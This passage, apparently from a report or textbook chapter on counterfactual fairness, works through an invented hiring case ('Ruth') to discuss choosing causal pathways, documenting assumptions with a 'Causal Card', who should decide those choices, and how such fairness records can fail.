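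Data can at least rule out some claims. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* tests statistically whether admission is independent of sex among applicants to the same department. If the test rejects independence, the admissions are unfair on every causal definition the paper considers, given its assumptions. If it doesn't, the right conclusion is that fairness is "undecidable", because sex could still have a direct effect that doesn't show up in the data.

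### Why these tools cannot choose the pathways

All three tools require someone to specify which effects count as unfair. Searching for graphs can suggest that group membership lowers experience, and bounds can limit how large that effect might be, but Ruth's employer can't use either to determine whether it may hold experience fixed.

Putting both moral positions on the list of models doesn't help either, although Russell and colleagues' method allows it. Suppose again that d is 2. Someone who lets experience change thinks the fair bonus for Ruth's group is 14 points, while someone who holds it fixed thinks it is 4. The method could produce a bonus of 9, which each of them thinks is wrong by five points. Such a compromise limits the damage from guessing wrong when we don't know the size of an effect. But this disagreement is moral, and although the two sides might accept 9 as a political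 settlement, neither has been given a reason to think it fair.

### Ten questions for designers

Kasirzadeh and Smart want designers to answer ten questions before they use a counterfactual to test for fairness or explain a decision. Some of these questions came up when we introduced Nora's case. They fall into four groups, and each group has at least one question that Ruth's employer would need to answer.

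| Subject | Kasirzadeh and Smart's questions | An issue for Ruth's employer |
|---|---|---|
| The category | What is it? Which view of it do we adopt, and why? How do we know about it, and whom do we consult? How does it operate in the world? | whether living in certain neighbourhoods is an effect of belonging to the group or part of it |
| The method | Nearest worlds or a causal model? Would a switch change the answer? What do we miss by turning the category into a variable? | whether one variable with the same effect on every member is good enough |
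| The comparison | What does "similar" mean here? Are our criteria for comparing worlds socially warranted? | why the Ruth outside the group keeps the same u and v |
| Harm | Does our view of the category harm efforts against injustice? | whether an average effect hides what the worst-off members lost |

The employer can easily say which method it used, and with some thought it can defend its criteria for comparison. The question about switching methods is much harder, because finding the nearest worlds requires ordering versions of Ruth's life by similarity, and nobody has supplied that ordering. If the employer writes an ordering that copies the choices in its causal model, the two methods will give the same answer and the check will be uninformative. If it writes a different ordering, a different answer may reflect only those new choices.

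The employer can't expect to settle what social categories are either, but it can check whether the answer changes Ruth's score by recomputing it under two or three of the main views. It would need to specify which features each view counts as part of the category, as in the mappings used for causal abstraction.

Saying what a variable leaves out is even harder, because the people who built the model may not know. To answer the question about harm, the employer would have to predict how others will use its test.

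The table's question about robustness covers only a switch between methods, so a designer could answer all ten questions without finding out that Ruth's result depends on whether experience is allowed to change. The table also covers whom to consult about the category, but not who makes the final decision.

### A record of Ruth's case

Zanna and colleagues propose a form, the Causal Card, to accompany any causal claim about fairness. It has six fields: the claim and the decision it concerns, the causal models considered, the assumptions and omissions that matter, how far the finding holds under other choices, how well supported the finding is as a result, and what the organisation did in response. We can combine these with the points a tester should write down about the category. Here is a short record for Ruth, with invented details about the evidence and the people involved.

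| Entry | Ruth's record |
|---|---|
| Question | Would Ruth have reached 75 had she not belonged to the group? The job begins with six months of training. |
| What we varied | Her group membership from birth, not an interviewer's belief about it. |
| What we let change | Her neighbourhood, because we can't show that it matters to the job. Her experience, because the training covers what she missed. |
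| What we held fixed, and why | u = 10 and v = 0, because her group does not affect them in our model. The formula and pass mark, because we are testing them. |
| Estimates | The group lowers the neighbourhood rating by 20 points and experience by 2 years (plausible range for experience: 1.2 to 2.8). |
| Result | 84, a pass. The range is 80 to 88. |
| Alternatives tried | Only experience changes: 80 (range 76 to 84), pass. Only neighbourhood changes: 74, fail. Nothing else changes: 70, fail. |
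| What would reverse the result | Holding experience fixed. No estimate of its effect within the range would. |
| Left out | Differences between members in how much experience they lost. |
| Who decided | The analyst estimated the effects. A panel of two managers, two staff from the group and an outside adviser chose what to let change, before seeing any applicant's score. One manager would have held experience fixed. |
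| Action | We invited Ruth to an interview. After a year we will check how recruits with adjusted scores did in training. |

Someone who disagrees with the result can see what to challenge. A critic who thinks six months of training can't replace two years of work could challenge the third entry, and would reverse the verdict by winning that argument. To reverse it by disputing the estimates, a critic would have to show that the true effect on experience is below 0.2 years, far outside the stated range.

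Zanna and colleagues classify individual claims, rather than whole models, as stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved. "Ruth would have passed" is assumption-sensitive, because it depends on letting experience change. "Ruth would have passed if both her neighbourhood and her experience had changed" is stable, because every estimate in the range supports it. The employer should put the condition in the same sentence as the verdict, since many people will read only that sentence.

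### Who should decide?

The division of labour in Ruth's record follows a suggestion by Zanna and colleagues. They think analysts are best placed to document a model's assumptions, but that judging which pathways are acceptable may also require lawyers, auditors, experts in the field and the people affected. An analyst who can estimate d has no special authority on whether an employer should make up for it.

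Members of Ruth's group can help answer both questions. They may know, for instance, that local firms fill most jobs through family contacts, which no personnel file would record. The analyst should treat this as evidence about d. They also have a stake in what is held fixed, but so do applicants outside the group who might lose a place. A panel that hears only one side will probably miss good arguments from the other.

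The employer also has an interest, since it pays for training and answers complaints, but it should not have the only say in a test of its own conduct. Where legislators or courts have decided what an employer may take into account, the panel has to follow them. It would be reasonable for the employer to make the remaining choices, publish its reasons, and let a regulator rerun the calculation with other choices. The regulator would need the formula and the applicants' records, which employers could provide in confidence if they are unwilling to publish them.

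### How records fail

A record of the choices is worthless if its writer has already seen the result. An employer that wants to reject Ruth can look at the four rows, see that she fails if experience stays fixed, and then write that its customers need experienced staff. Because that is a good reason, nobody reading the record could tell that the employer chose it to fit the result it wanted. Simson and colleagues' 28 ways of testing a system leave even more room to choose a test by its result and justify it afterward.

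Dating the choices helps, as does making them for a whole group of applicants at once. An analyst who discovers a real mistake after seeing the results should correct it, keep the original choice and both results in the record, and explain the change there.

Other records list assumptions without testing them. A reader who sees "We assume that group membership lowers experience by two years" can't tell whether an error of six months would matter. It wouldn't for Ruth, and the record should include that result. A list of forty untested assumptions may be worse than a list of three, because the reader has to guess which ones could change the verdict.

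A careful record can lose its qualifications when people summarise it. Zanna and colleagues contrast finding no causal pathway from race "under this specification" with the much stronger claim that race has no causal influence on the outcome. A manager may present the second claim when the analyst reported only the first. Zanna and colleagues add that an organisation that fails to establish unfairness under one model should not claim on that basis that the system is fair.

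A mistake is hardest to detect when every alternative shares it. In one of Okubo's simulations, the true causal graph was missing from the list, yet each of the wrong graphs gave a consistent and statistically significant answer, and nothing in the results suggested a problem. Recomputing under more of the listed choices would not have helped, but evidence from outside the analysis can help. For the job training programme, Okubo could compare the estimates with experimental results, which agreed with the two supported graphs and ruled out the estimates that only the unsupported graph allowed.

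Ruth's employer can get some outside evidence by following its recruits through training. If those with adjusted scores do badly, the employer was probably wrong to think that six months would make up for the missing experience. If they do well, the employer still won't know whether group membership caused the gap, or whether making up for it was right.

Whether records like these change what organisations do is a separate question. Zanna and colleagues filled in their card for the census data to show how it works, but didn't try it in an organisation. Their example shows that an analyst can use the card to keep conflicting results visible, but not whether a manager who reads it will decide differently. To find out, a researcher could give some hiring panels a full record and others only the verdict, then compare how often the two groups question a choice or change a decision. The researcher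 could also test whether panels that have to fill in a record choose differently from those that don't, since most of a record's benefit might come from filling it in.
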